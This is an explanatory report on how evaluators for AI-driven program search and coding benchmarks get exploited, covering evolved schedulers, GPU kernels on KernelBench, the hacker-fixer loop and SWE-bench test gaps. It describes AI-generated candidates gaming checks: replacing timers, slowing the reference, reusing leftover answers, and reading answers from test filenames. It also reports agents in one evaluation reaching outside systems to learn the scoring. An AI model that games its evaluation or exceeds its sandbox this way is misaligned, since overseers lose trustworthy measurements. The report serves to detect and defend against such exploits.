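Some tasks have no simple invariant. In another of the Berkeley problems, several language-model agents wrote software together, and the evaluator lowered the score for each failure it detected in their teamwork. Some of those failures concerned verification, so the search removed the agent that verified the work. The resulting team completed 30% of its programming tasks, compared with 40% for the original team and 53% for the best evolved one. Cheng and colleagues could see the exploit because they also measured task completion, which the search was not optimising.

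### Limits on editing

The language model was supposed to change only the function that chose the routes, but it was allowed to rewrite the whole file, so the data-transfer candidates could skip parts of the data. A model-placement candidate deleted the variable that held the GPU memory limit. It then caught the resulting runtime error and continued, which let it ignore the limit.

Cheng and colleagues recommend making targeted edits inside a marked block, as AlphaEvolve does, and keeping the memory limit outside that block. They report that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot with full rewrites, though they give no counts. They suggest allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more varied programs, and first removing from the file any code the search does not need.

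Edit limits protect the code around an algorithm but don't ensure that its output is valid. They probably would not have prevented the load-balancing exploit, because the candidate had to be able to set the number of copies of each expert. The evaluator should also keep its own copy of constants such as the memory limit and check every placement against them.

### Detailed feedback and overfitting

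Cheng and colleagues tested how much feedback to give the language model besides the score. They used the task of scheduling jobs on spot instances, which are cloud machines that cost 60% to 90% less than regular ones but that the provider can take back at any time. A scheduling program has to decide when to use spot instances, when to wait and when to pay full price so that a job meets its deadline.

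| Feedback | What the language model received | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Overall cost | 7.7% |
| Moderate | The five worst scenarios | 13.0% |
| Detailed | Several measurements for every recorded workload | 10.2% |

The overall cost alone did not show the language model where a program was going wrong. The five worst scenarios gave it specific problems to solve. Cheng and colleagues think that this detailed feedback led to overfitting, with programs too closely tailored to the workloads in the search. For example, detailed results might show that spot instances in one recording usually returned after three hours. A program that always waited three hours would save money on that recording but could waste time on others.

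The experiment provides clearer evidence for giving some feedback than for limiting it. Cheng and colleagues do not report how much results varied between runs, and the gap between moderate and detailed feedback is only 2.8 percentage points. In the main experiment, OpenEvolve's costs on this task with GPT-5 had a standard deviation of about 4% over three runs. Overfitting would also produce better results on the workloads used in the search than on new ones, but they do not report the two separately.

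They also write that programs evolved on a single pattern of spot availability did worse on new workloads. But the appendix they cite compares searches that used 3% of the training data with searches that used all of it, and describes the resulting curves as similar.

Poudel and colleagues' results are better evidence of overfitting. They evolved one policy while discarding 12% of the cache, and it scored 85.5 out of 100. With 25% discarded, it scored about 20 points below existing methods, and with 83% discarded, about 40 points below. They then changed the information available to the policy and ran the search with 83% discarded. The new policy beat every method they compared it with when at least 75% of the cache was discarded, but only on tests that mostly involved finding information in a long text. On a test of understanding long documents, it scored 0.187, while an existing method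 scored 0.264.

Testing on new workloads is therefore most useful when they differ from the old ones in ways that matter in practice. More recordings at 12% would probably not have revealed the weakness at 83%. Cheng and colleagues used only 30% of their recordings for feedback in the main spot-instance experiment, so most of the workloads used for the final result were new to the search. But all of them came from the same collection, and future availability may follow other patterns.

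### Noisy scores

Simulators can be as noisy as timing measurements. In the Berkeley network task, data flows started at slightly different random times in each run, so a mediocre candidate could win by luck.

Suppose 1,000 candidates all have a true score of 100, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest measured score will be about 106.5 on average, although no candidate is better than the others. If the evaluator averages nine measurements of each candidate, the standard deviation falls to 2/√9, or about 0.67, and the highest score falls to about 102.2, which is still about 2.2 above the true score.

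Noise can also make a search reject real improvements. If a new program is truly one point better than its parent, a single measurement of each will rank it lower about 36% of the time. With nine measurements each, this falls to about 14%. GEPA is vulnerable to this because it first tests a candidate on a small sample and drops it if it doesn't beat its parent. On the network task, it rejected 89% to 97% of candidates, and its three runs with GPT-5 ended with exactly the same score as the human-designed algorithm. Many of those candidates may have been bad, but the other two systems found better programs with the same model.

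Cheng and colleagues recommend taking the median of several measurements because a single extreme value barely affects it. They also advise waiting before summarising which ideas have worked, because ShinkaEvolve's early summaries could include ideas that scored well only by luck. They consider OpenEvolve the most resistant to noise because it keeps a varied population of programs. The final scores only partly support this. With GPT-5, OpenEvolve's results on the network task varied less between runs than ShinkaEvolve's, but with Gemini 3 they varied more.

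Measuring every candidate nine times takes nine times as long as measuring each once. A faster approach is to measure each candidate once, then measure the best 20 again with new random seeds and rank them only by the new results. For 1,000 candidates, measuring each finalist nine more times adds 180 runs, while measuring every candidate nine times instead of once adds 8,000. The new results also show whether a program had adapted to the old seeds.

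In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) compared designs for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training starts from random values, so one design can produce both good and bad probes, and a design can look good by luck. To account for this, the researchers trained each design with 100 random seeds, picked the probe with the lowest error on validation data, and measured it on separate test data.

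Picking the best seed lowered the error score by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical seed. Choosing a better design lowered it much more, from 0.064 for a typical seed of a simple linear probe to 0.025 for a typical seed of the best design. The researchers picked seeds using validation data, but another seed often did much better on the test data.

Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve an existing type of probe. To compare two designs, they repeatedly drew random samples from each design's 100 probes, picked the probe with the lowest validation error in each sample, and counted how often one design's pick beat the other's on the test data. AlphaEvolve's design beat the original in more than 96% of these comparisons, but it beat the best design the researchers had made themselves about half the time. The main results list test errors of 2.53% for AlphaEvolve's probe and 2.64%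 for the researchers' probe, which on their own could suggest that the search produced a slightly better design.

Repeated measurement only helps with random error. A load balancer that ignores most experts will get the same excellent score every time, and so will a scheduler that works only on the workloads in the test.

### Comparing the new program with the old one

Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and investigates where their behaviour differs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, use it to look for workloads on which an evolved program does worse than the one it replaces. Call the original program P and the evolved one P′. A workload reveals a weakness if it meets any of four conditions:

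- **Correctness:** P′ crashes or returns an invalid result, and P does not.
- **Running time:** P′ takes more than F_t times as long as P.
- **Memory:** P′ uses more than F_m times as much memory as P.
- **Solution quality:** P′ gets a lower quality score than P.

The user sets the limits F_t and F_m. If F_t is 2, for example, P′ has a weakness when P takes one second and P′ takes three. The tool, AICHILLES, only has to compare two results, so nobody needs to know the best possible schedule.

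The search for such workloads has six steps:

1. AICHILLES reads the evaluator's code and extracts the quantities that describe a workload, such as the number of GPUs.
2. A language model infers which values and combinations are valid. For instance, every model must be small enough to fit on one GPU.
3. AICHILLES generates some workloads and runs P on them. If P fails, the language model revises the rules.
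4. Four language-model agents, one for each condition, modify earlier workloads to make P′ do worse than P.
5. AICHILLES runs P′ on each new workload and records how often each line of its code executes. It skips workloads that only repeat behaviour it has already seen, and runs P on the others to compare the results.
6. It groups the workloads it finds by the function in P′ that dominates the run, and counts each group as one weakness.

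The agents have separate goals because a single agent that found a crash tended to keep producing similar crashes. Counting line executions helps with slow programs, where the problem is often a familiar loop that runs far too many times.

Zhou and colleagues tested 30 programs, the highest-scoring one for each combination of five systems tasks, three search systems and two language models. AICHILLES found 49 weaknesses: 25 in running time, 11 in memory, 7 in correctness and 6 in solution quality. These totals depend on the time and memory limits and on how faults are grouped, since two faults in one function count as one weakness.

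They also compared AICHILLES with random testing, property-based testing, another automated testing method, and a single language-model agent. Each had six hours and the same list of workload quantities. The other methods found some crashes, but none found a loss of solution quality. Such losses often appeared only with a particular combination of values, so changing one value at a time did not reveal them.

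An evolved program can depend on an assumption that its test workloads never break, as one crash shows. The original load balancer added one copy of an expert at a time and recalculated the load after each. An evolved version saved time by choosing up to 20 experts at once. With only 8 experts to copy, its list had 8 entries, but the program still tried to read 20 and crashed. The shortcut could also reduce quality, because copying a popular expert may change which expert should be copied next, but the evolved program kept working through its old list.

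### From 45 lines to 456

The Prism system places several language models on a shared group of GPUs. Its placement algorithm tries to avoid leaving any GPU with too many requests and too little memory for its cache. It calculates each GPU's pressure by dividing the demand from the models on that GPU by the memory left for the cache. Demand counts for more when a model has to respond quickly. A placement scores higher when the highest pressure on any GPU is lower.

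The original rule takes 45 lines of code. It sorts the models by demand and puts each one on the GPU with the lowest current pressure that has room for it. Zhou and colleagues examined two evolved replacements, both written with Claude Opus 4.6:

- **OpenEvolve's version, 66 lines:** It sorts models by demand multiplied by size. For each possible GPU, it calculates the pressure after placement and compares it with the pressure on all the others.
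- **Engram's version, 456 lines:** It tries several orders and placement rules. After each attempt, it repeatedly tests whether moving or swapping models would help.

OpenEvolve's and Engram's versions both scored higher than the original on the benchmark, but both slow down more as the system grows. With M models and G GPUs, the original makes about M × G checks. OpenEvolve's version makes about M × G², because it looks at all the other GPUs each time it considers one. For 100 models, that is 6,400 checks instead of 800 on 8 GPUs, and 409,600 instead of 6,400 on 64 GPUs. Engram's version does even more work per placement, and its length probably makes it harder to maintain. The delay matters because a cluster has to calculate new placements when demand changes, and a slow algorithm may finish after demand has changed again.

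The OpenEvolve version's sorting rule can also lead to worse placements. A small model with a demand of 10 and a size of 5 gets a value of 50, while a large model with a demand of 4 and a size of 20 gets 80. The large model goes first, although the small one has more than twice the demand. This order may work well on the benchmark but badly on a workload with many small, busy models.

Zhou and colleagues argue that Engram's version can also lose quality, because it accepts only changes that help immediately and may miss a better placement that takes several steps to reach. But the evidence for this risk is weaker, since their automated search found no loss of solution quality in any of Engram's programs.

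### Adding the checks to the search

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent the weaknesses during the search, using Claude Opus 4.6 with a system called AdaEvolve. They first added a warning about the four types of weakness to the prompt, but all five resulting programs still had at least one. Next, they ran AICHILLES on every candidate, penalized any that had a weakness, and showed the language model the workload that had exposed it.

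AICHILLES found no weaknesses in the five programs selected this way. The table shows how much each search improved on the human-designed program, calculated from the reported scores:

| Task | Without the checks | With the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 49.8% | 3.9% |
| Model placement (Prism) | 19.9% | 0% |
| Ordering tables for language models | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| GPU load balancing | 11.9% | 21.4% |
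| Data transfer between clouds | −0.1% | −0.1% |

The gain shrank on three tasks and disappeared on Prism. It grew on load balancing, so robustness does not always reduce performance. Zhou and colleagues report one score per setting, so some of the differences may come from the randomness of the search.

Prism's gain may have disappeared because the higher score had depended on harmful shortcuts, or because the checks were too strict. Under Zhou and colleagues' definition, a program fails the quality condition if it does worse than the original on even one valid workload. A new placement rule that was better on 99 workloads and slightly worse on the hundredth would fail, as would many other useful improvements. It would be more practical to allow small losses, especially on unlikely workloads. Another option is to run both algorithms and keep the better placement, if there is time.

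AICHILLES had also guided the search, so the clean result is not an independent check. A different tool, or workloads kept out of the search, might reveal other weaknesses.

### Limits of using the old program as an oracle

Comparing P′ with P can only reveal where the new program is worse, so it misses mistakes that both programs make. Workloads that crash P may even drop out of the search, because AICHILLES treats the crash as evidence that its rules for valid workloads are wrong.

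The comparison is also unreliable if the quality score is flawed. The load balancer that gave zero weight to 97% of experts appeared to balance the load very well, so it could have passed the quality condition. Only a separate rule, such as requiring a copy of every expert, would have shown that its output was invalid. The evaluator needs such rules before its comparison with the old program can be trusted.

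A valid workload may also be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues' example of the load-balancing crash has 8 experts and 288 places for copies, a combination some operators may never use. An engineer has to decide whether to fix the program, or document the limit and reject such inputs. Similarly, a tenfold slowdown may be fine for nightly planning, but not for scheduling transactions that should finish in milliseconds.

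A new problem may have no existing program to compare with. When Cheng and colleagues extended the spot-instance task to several cloud regions, they found no published algorithm, so they adapted the single-region algorithm. The adapted version tried other regions in a fixed order whenever the local one had no spot instances. The evolved program was 17% cheaper on average, but only compared with this simple extension, which the researchers had made themselves.

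## GPU kernels: protecting the evaluator from the code it runs

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one calculation, such as multiplying two matrices, in parallel on a graphics processor. Neural networks consist largely of such calculations, so faster kernels make them cheaper to train and run. The task seems ideal for program search because few people can write a fast kernel, but checking one looks easy. The evaluator runs the kernel, compares its output with a trusted program's, and times both. The scheduling and placement candidates mostly exploited gaps in their evaluators' rules, but a kernel candidate can also tamper with the evaluator itself if both run in the same process.

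### How KernelBench measures a speed-up

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, collected 250 tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task supplies a reference program written in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks. The candidate has to compute the same result faster. The evaluator works in four steps:

1. It compiles and loads the candidate.
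2. It runs both programs on five sets of random inputs and rejects the candidate if any output differs from the reference by more than a set tolerance.
3. It runs each program three times to warm up, then times 100 runs and takes the mean.
4. It divides the reference's mean time by the candidate's. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speed-up is 2×.

The comparison needs a tolerance because a kernel may add numbers in a different order, which changes how they round. But with a tolerance of 0.01, a candidate that returns only zeros can pass any task whose true outputs all lie within 0.005 of zero. *KernelBench v0.1*, Scaling Intelligence Lab's update to its benchmark, reports that the research organisation METR removed 43 tasks when it reused the benchmark, some because their outputs were too small for the tolerance. *The FM Agent* (2025), which describes another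 search system, tightened the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001. However, a very strict tolerance can reject legitimate kernels that use faster but less precise arithmetic.

Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether five inputs were enough by testing 100 generated kernels on both five and 100 inputs. The verdicts agreed for every kernel. Fifty kernels passed on all the inputs, and the 19 that returned wrong values did so on all of them. Five inputs therefore seem enough to catch ordinary mistakes. The result is weaker evidence about kernels that a search has selected for their scores, because those may work only on the kind of input the evaluator generates.

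### What a candidate can reach

A submission contains the kernel and some Python code that loads and calls it. Python code can replace most functions and alter most objects in its own process, including those of an evaluator running there. The AlphaEvolve candidate that redefined the length of a list relied on the same ability.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, gathered 15 exploit strategies from public reports about KernelBench. Eleven of them interfere with the checking or timing:

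| Part of the measurement | How a candidate can distort it |
|---|---|
| Clock | Replace the timing function, or do the work when the clock is not running |
| Reference output | Return leftover memory that still holds the reference's answer |
| Inputs | Alter them before the reference runs, or reuse an answer from an earlier run |
| Size of the task | Shrink it so that there is less to compute |
| Reference's running time | Change a shared setting that makes the reference slower |

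The last row matters because the score is a ratio, so slowing the reference raises it just as speeding up the candidate does. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, one candidate found the reference program in memory and gave it extra work before each timed run, and the evaluator reported a speed-up of 93,862×.

The other four strategies exploit the task. For example, if a program averages an error over a huge set of random numbers, the average is almost the same every time, so a candidate can return the expected value without computing anything. Protecting the clock and the memory does not prevent this.

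### The AI CUDA Engineer

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that wrote kernels in CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for programming its GPUs. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes how language models first translated each KernelBench task into a working kernel. The system then ran an evolutionary search, prompting the models with up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, to write better ones. The paper claimed kernels at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52× on those tasks and speed-ups of more than 50× on a few operations.

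Outside analysts could not reproduce the speed-ups Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reprints the company's correction in an update dated 24 February. Sakana AI admitted that the system had sometimes skipped the correctness check by using "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", and that the system had also found exploits in the tasks. The company apologised, said it had strengthened the evaluator, and promised to revise the paper.

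Sakana AI knew before the announcement that its search could exploit the evaluator, and had already thrown out some results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run. Removing one exploit did not make the remaining high scores trustworthy. The largest were probably the least reliable, because a fake speed-up can exceed what the hardware allows.

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), introduced a stricter benchmark and gave examples of kernels that passed KernelBench's checks with fake speed-ups of 50× to 120×. The kernels published with the original report are still useful, but other researchers have to filter them. For *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers reviewed the fastest supposedly correct kernel for each of 59 tasks.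 If a kernel exploited the evaluator or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Researchers have usually patched evaluators by hand after someone noticed an exploit. Zhong and colleagues wanted to find and fix the weaknesses automatically. They first measured how common the weaknesses are in 1,968 command-line tasks from five benchmarks for AI agents. They hid each task's tests from three models and told the models to pass them without doing the task.

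At least one exploit attempt succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to write a script that determines the health of disks from diagnostic data. Instead of using the data, the agent's script took its answers from the names of the test files, which contained words like "healthy" and "failing". A language-model judge separated exploits from legitimate solutions, and the researchers found no errors when they checked the first 49 flagged tasks by hand. The 16% is an estimate of how many tasks an attacker can exploit, not of how often models cheat unprompted. The models would probably have exploited more tasks if they had had more attempts or been able to see the tests.

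The hacker-fixer loop then repairs an evaluator in repeated rounds:

1. **Attack:** One model, the hacker, gets up to three attempts to pass the evaluator without doing the task. If all three fail, the loop stops.
2. **Patch:** Another model, the fixer, studies the successful exploit and changes the evaluator to block it.
3. **Validate:** A solver submits a legitimate solution. If the patched evaluator accepts it, the patch stays. Otherwise the loop discards the patch and shows the fixer what went wrong.

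Without the solver, a fixer could block every exploit by rejecting everything. The loop runs for at most ten rounds, not counting rounds that only import patches from other tasks.

Zhong and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash as hacker and fixer, then tested the repaired evaluators against the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro and, on KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7. They gave the weaker model two advantages to make up for the difference. One is verifier access, which lets the hacker read the evaluator's code. Hackers with this access twice used the exploit that slowed the reference, which never appeared in 49 attempts without access on the same task. A patch for that weakness also protects against attackers who cannot read the code.

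The other advantage is a shared pool of patches. All the single-operation tasks in KernelBench use the same evaluator code, so a fix for one task can protect the others. Fixers submit general patches to the pool, and the other tasks import them. In the main run, 45 tasks contributed 171 changes. The final evaluator for multiplying square matrices used patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

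Both advantages reduced the share of known exploits that still worked on the matrix task at the end. The share was 52% with neither, 6% with only the pool, 2% with only verifier access, and zero with both.

### Blocking legitimate kernels

The headline result on KernelBench is that the success rate of known exploits fell from 62% to 0%. Because the tasks share an evaluator, Zhong and colleagues measured this on the matrix task alone. The table gives the results for submissions by Gemini 3.1 Pro:

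| | Original evaluator | Loop's final evaluator | After relaxing two defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known exploits that succeed | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks without hints that succeed | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate attempts accepted | 98% | 0% | 98% |

The evaluator in the middle column stops every attack but is useless, because it also rejects every legitimate attempt. One of the fixer's defences had disabled a Python feature for inspecting running code. PyTorch's standard function for compiling a kernel from source text needs that feature, and the task instructions show solutions that use the function. To save time, the researchers had used the reference solution instead of a language model as the solver on KernelBench. The reference never compiles a kernel this way, so it still passed, and the loop kept the patch.

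Another defence ran each measurement in a new thread, a separate line of execution within the program. This broke kernels that opened their own connection to NVIDIA's matrix library, because such a connection works only in the thread that created it. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write such kernels, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. After a fixer repaired the compilation problem in one round, the evaluator accepted 94% of Gemini's legitimate attempts but only 22% of Claude's. Later rounds imported the faulty defence from the pool again, which undid the repair.

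After the loop ended, the researchers showed the fixer a legitimate kernel that the evaluator rejected and asked for the smallest change that would let it pass. The fixer relaxed both defences without letting any of the test attacks succeed. This suggests keeping a collection of legitimate solutions in different styles and running all of them after every patch, because a single reference solution can reveal only the false rejects that affect its own style. Benchmarks for repairing bugs have the same problem.

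A program search might still be able to exploit the evaluator despite the 0% result. Zhong and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it reported a speed-up of at least 12×, to avoid counting some arguably legitimate kernels. A fake speed-up of 3× would therefore count as a failed attack, although it could easily win a search. The attackers also received no feedback from the evaluator, and the researchers scored the same submissions against every version of it. But a search receives a score after each candidate and can adapt to the defences.

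### Why Terminal Bench improved less

On 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, one of the command-line benchmarks in the audit, the loop lowered the success rate of known exploits from 50% to 39%, and of attacks without hints from 39% to 17%. Acceptance of legitimate attempts also fell, from 76% to 65%, even though a language model acted as solver. On a task about debugging a statistical model, for instance, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation. The comparison caught programs that faked the result but also rejected solutions that had improved the model in a different way.

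Patches transfer less well between these tasks because each has its own tests. The agent also controls a whole computer, and by default the tests later run on it with the same permissions. All eight known exploits tampered with programs or settings that the tests rely on. The most successful left a background process running to interfere with the tests, and its success rate fell only from 87% to 73%.

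People had devised those eight exploits, and the loop can fix only the exploits its hacker finds. Attacks without hints were probably easier to stop because they came from a model similar to the hacker. When the hacker could not read the tests, the patches raised the known exploits' success rate from 43% to 51%, not counting solutions a judge found legitimate. Zhong and colleagues think the extra test code gave these exploits more to target.

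Some tasks can't be verified by changing the tests alone. One task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the data. From inside the test environment, this looks the same as ordinary deletion, so the evaluator would need access to the underlying disk.

### Separating the candidate from the measurement

Most of the exploits against the checking and timing worked because the candidate could change something that determined its score. The most reliable defence is to run the reference, the candidate and the evaluator in three separate processes. The evaluator sends each program its own copy of the inputs and receives plain numbers in return. It keeps the original inputs and compares the outputs itself, so a candidate can't change the reference's data or find the reference's answer in leftover memory.

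The evaluator also has to prevent the candidate from tampering with the timer. The evaluator produced by Zhong and colleagues' loop saves the original timing functions before it loads the candidate, and waits for all GPU work to finish before it stops the timer. It also rejects outputs that postpone the calculation until they are read. Timing from a separate process is safer still, but it adds the time needed to send messages. If that overhead were 0.05 milliseconds, it would be almost four times the 0.013 milliseconds that KernelBench's original ReLU task took. Scaling Intelligence Lab has since enlarged the task because the time needed to launch a kernel was already distorting the results. It now takes about 7 milliseconds, so the same overhead would add less than 1%.

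The candidate also should not be able to write to the tests, the stored answers or the recorded score. For tasks that produce a file, the evaluator can copy the file to a clean computer and test it there, which leaves behind any altered programs and background processes. This is harder when the task is to configure the computer itself, but the evaluator should at least bring its own tools to inspect it. The evaluator also has to isolate the candidate from the network. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined a July 2026 evaluation in which OpenAI agents reached outside systems, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

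### Fresh inputs and a fair baseline

Isolation does not fix weak test inputs. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a candidate for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. The candidate returned its input whenever the input had the shape used in the test. All the test values lay between 0 and 1, so the answer was always right, and the evaluator reported a speed-up of 374×.

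Zhang and colleagues therefore check each kernel on the original input values and on the same values tripled, multiplied by 0.01, and with their signs reversed. The reversed signs expose the ReLU shortcut. All four sets of inputs have the same shapes, because engineers legitimately write kernels for one particular size. These tests are a held-out check only if the search never uses their results. The evaluator should also draw new values for every timed run, from a random seed that the candidate kernel cannot predict, so that the kernel cannot reuse stored answers.

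The PyTorch baseline used to calculate speed-up also needs checking. KernelBench ran its baseline without TF32, a setting that makes matrix multiplication much faster on recent NVIDIA GPUs with little loss of accuracy. A kernel could therefore get a large speed-up just by using hardware that PyTorch can also use after a one-line change. Zhang and colleagues turned TF32 on and tested seven models, scoring each on its fastest correct kernel from five attempts per task. The average speed-up of the best model, GPT-5.5, fell from 1.43× to 0.88×, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch on average.

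The fairer baseline caused most of this drop on sequences of operations. It lowered GPT-5.5's score from 1.67× to 0.88×, and adding the hidden inputs lowered it to 0.85×. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations than on sequences, reducing the score from 1.37× to 1.17× on their own. Adding the new baseline lowered it to 0.90×. 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels also used more memory than PyTorch.

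An evaluator can also compare the measured times with what the hardware allows. Scaling Intelligence Lab works through the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100:

- **Arithmetic:** The task takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. At the GPU's peak rate of 990 trillion per second, this needs at least 0.138 milliseconds.
- **Memory:** Reading both matrices and writing the result moves about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes per second, this needs at least 0.029 milliseconds.

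No kernel that does the full calculation can take less than the larger of these, 0.138 milliseconds. Suppose that PyTorch, the reference, and a candidate both really take 0.2 milliseconds. If the candidate tampers with the clock to fake a 10× speed-up, its recorded time is 0.02 milliseconds, which is below that minimum. If it slows the reference to 2 milliseconds instead, its own time looks normal, but the reference takes ten times as long as in an earlier run without the candidate. To catch both exploits, the evaluator needs to compare the candidate's time with the minimum and the reference's time with the earlier run.

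A smaller faked speed-up can pass these checks. A recorded time of 0.15 milliseconds is physically possible and would give a speed-up of 1.33×, so the checks cannot replace isolation. Scaling Intelligence Lab found that new exploits kept appearing after it had patched the old ones, and the new ones were often harder to detect. The lab recommends carefully inspecting any kernel with a high score, even one that has passed every automated check.

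## SWE-bench: what unit tests wrongly accept and reject

SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. An AI agent receives one of these along with the project's code, and has to write a patch (a set of changes to the code). The evaluator then runs unit tests to decide whether the patch works. An evaluator for GPU kernels can calculate the right answer for any input by running a reference program, but SWE-bench relies on the inputs and expected results that the project's developers happened to write down.

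### How an issue becomes a task

The projects keep their code on GitHub, where users report a bug or a missing feature by opening an issue. A developer resolves it with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that usually contains new tests as well as the fix. SWE-bench turns the two into a task as follows:

1. It takes the project's code as it was before the fix, and keeps the developer's fix as the reference patch.
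2. It runs the project's tests on the code with and without the reference patch.
3. Tests that fail without the patch and pass with it form the first group, called FAIL_TO_PASS. Tests that pass both times form the second, PASS_TO_PASS.
4. The agent sees the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch succeeds only if every test in both groups passes.

Several versions of the benchmark are in use. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three in the table, and CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes the last, which comes from Scale AI.

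| Version | Tasks | How it differs |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | The original set, from 12 Python projects |
| Lite | 300 | More self-contained bug fixes |
| Verified | 500 | Engineers reviewed the tests and descriptions |
| Pro (public part) | 731 | Harder tasks in Python, Go, TypeScript and JavaScript |

Passing the first group of tests shows that the reported fault is gone, at least on the inputs the developers tried. A patch that changes nothing always fails, because every test in this group fails on the old code. Passing the second group shows that the old behaviour covered by tests still works, so an agent can't remove a tested feature to get rid of a bug. The agent sees neither group, so it can't write a lookup table of the expected answers. People who know the project wrote the tests, which can be run on thousands of patches without anyone reading the code. Even SWE-ABS, the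 strictest of the later audits, upheld about 80% of the accepted patches.

The tests don't measure whether a maintainer would merge the patch, or whether it opens a security hole.

### Patches that deleted code

Researchers in automated program repair ran into weak tests long before language models wrote patches. GenProg, an early system, searched for a patch that made a failing test pass. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), it randomly deleted, added and replaced pieces of the program, taking any code it added from elsewhere in the same program. It scored each candidate patch by how many tests the patched program passed. GenProg's creators reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

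Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined those patches. For 37 of the 55 bugs, none of the patches produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the test scripts checked only the program's exit code, where 0 normally means success, so a patch could pass by making the program stop early with a 0. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, add that when GenProg repaired the PHP interpreter, the tests relied partly on the patched interpreter to judge the results. The same weakness arises when GPU kernels share a process with their evaluator.

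GenProg produced correct patches for only 2 of the 105 bugs. Of its 110 patches that gave the right output on every test, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or inserting a statement that skips it. Some introduced new vulnerabilities by removing safety checks. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only delete or skip code. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

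Deleting code is sometimes the correct way to fix a bug. *A Comprehensive Study of Code-removal Patches in Automated Program Repair* (2020) gives the example of a bug in a PHP string-comparison function, where Kali's deletion was equivalent to the developers' fix. The test suites were too weak to distinguish such deletions from harmful ones.

Qi and colleagues corrected GenProg's test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran the search on the bugs it had patched wrongly. GenProg found no patches. They suggest that it may have been unable to produce the correct patches with the edits available to it, or that its score may have given it too little guidance. Most of the bugs had only one failing test, so the original program already passed all but one, and no candidate could score between the original and a complete success. AlphaEvolve's users avoid this pass-or-fail problem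 by using smooth scores.

SWE-bench closes some of these gaps. Its tests stay hidden from the agent, and the second group checks that much of the existing behaviour still works. But the developers wrote those tests for one particular fix, which they could read, and had no reason to anticipate every other patch an agent might write.

### A wrong patch that passes

The task django-11276 comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django's `escape()` function replaces characters that have a special meaning in web pages with harmless codes, and the task is to change the format of those codes. Another function, `urlize()`, turns web addresses in text into links. It receives text that `escape()` has already processed, so it first has to convert the codes back.

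The developers therefore changed both functions. Trae, a coding agent, changed only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still looked for codes in the old format. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe to Generate* that Trae's patch passes all the developers' tests, because they check the output of `escape()` but not what `urlize()` does with it. The developers' patch passes a test that runs both functions and checks the final link, but Trae's patch fails it.

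In this task no test runs the faulty code, while in others the tests run it but do not check what matters. One Django fix makes a function return page objects, which hold a page's contents and other information about the page. The test converts the result to a plain list and compares only the contents. A patch that returns just the raw contents therefore passes, although other code that expects a page object would break.

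A third kind of gap is easy to mistake for good testing, because the right line runs and the test checks its result, but only on an easy input. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, give an example from the task django-10973, in which Django passes a database password to another program:

```python
env['PGPASSWORD'] = passwd        # 25 agents' patches
env['PGPASSWORD'] = str(passwd)   # developers' patch
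```

The other program accepts only text. The two lines do the same thing when the password is already text, as it is in the original test, which uses "secret". If somebody has stored the password as a number, the first line causes an error.

Li and colleagues sorted a random sample of 77 tasks with weak tests by what the tests missed:

| Gap in the tests | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few inputs | 43 | Only one of several security settings |
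| Part of the fix never runs | 15 | A custom option but not the default |
| Weak checks on the result | 13 | A page's contents but not its type |
| Unrealistic surroundings | 6 | No password already set on the computer |

### Coverage and its limits

Coverage measures how much of a program the tests run. Line coverage is the share of lines that run at least once, and branch coverage is the share of possible directions the program takes at its decision points. Low coverage is a warning, since a test can't find a fault in code it never reaches. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) cites a study of 998 bugs in which GenProg and a similar system produced better patches when their test suites had higher coverage.

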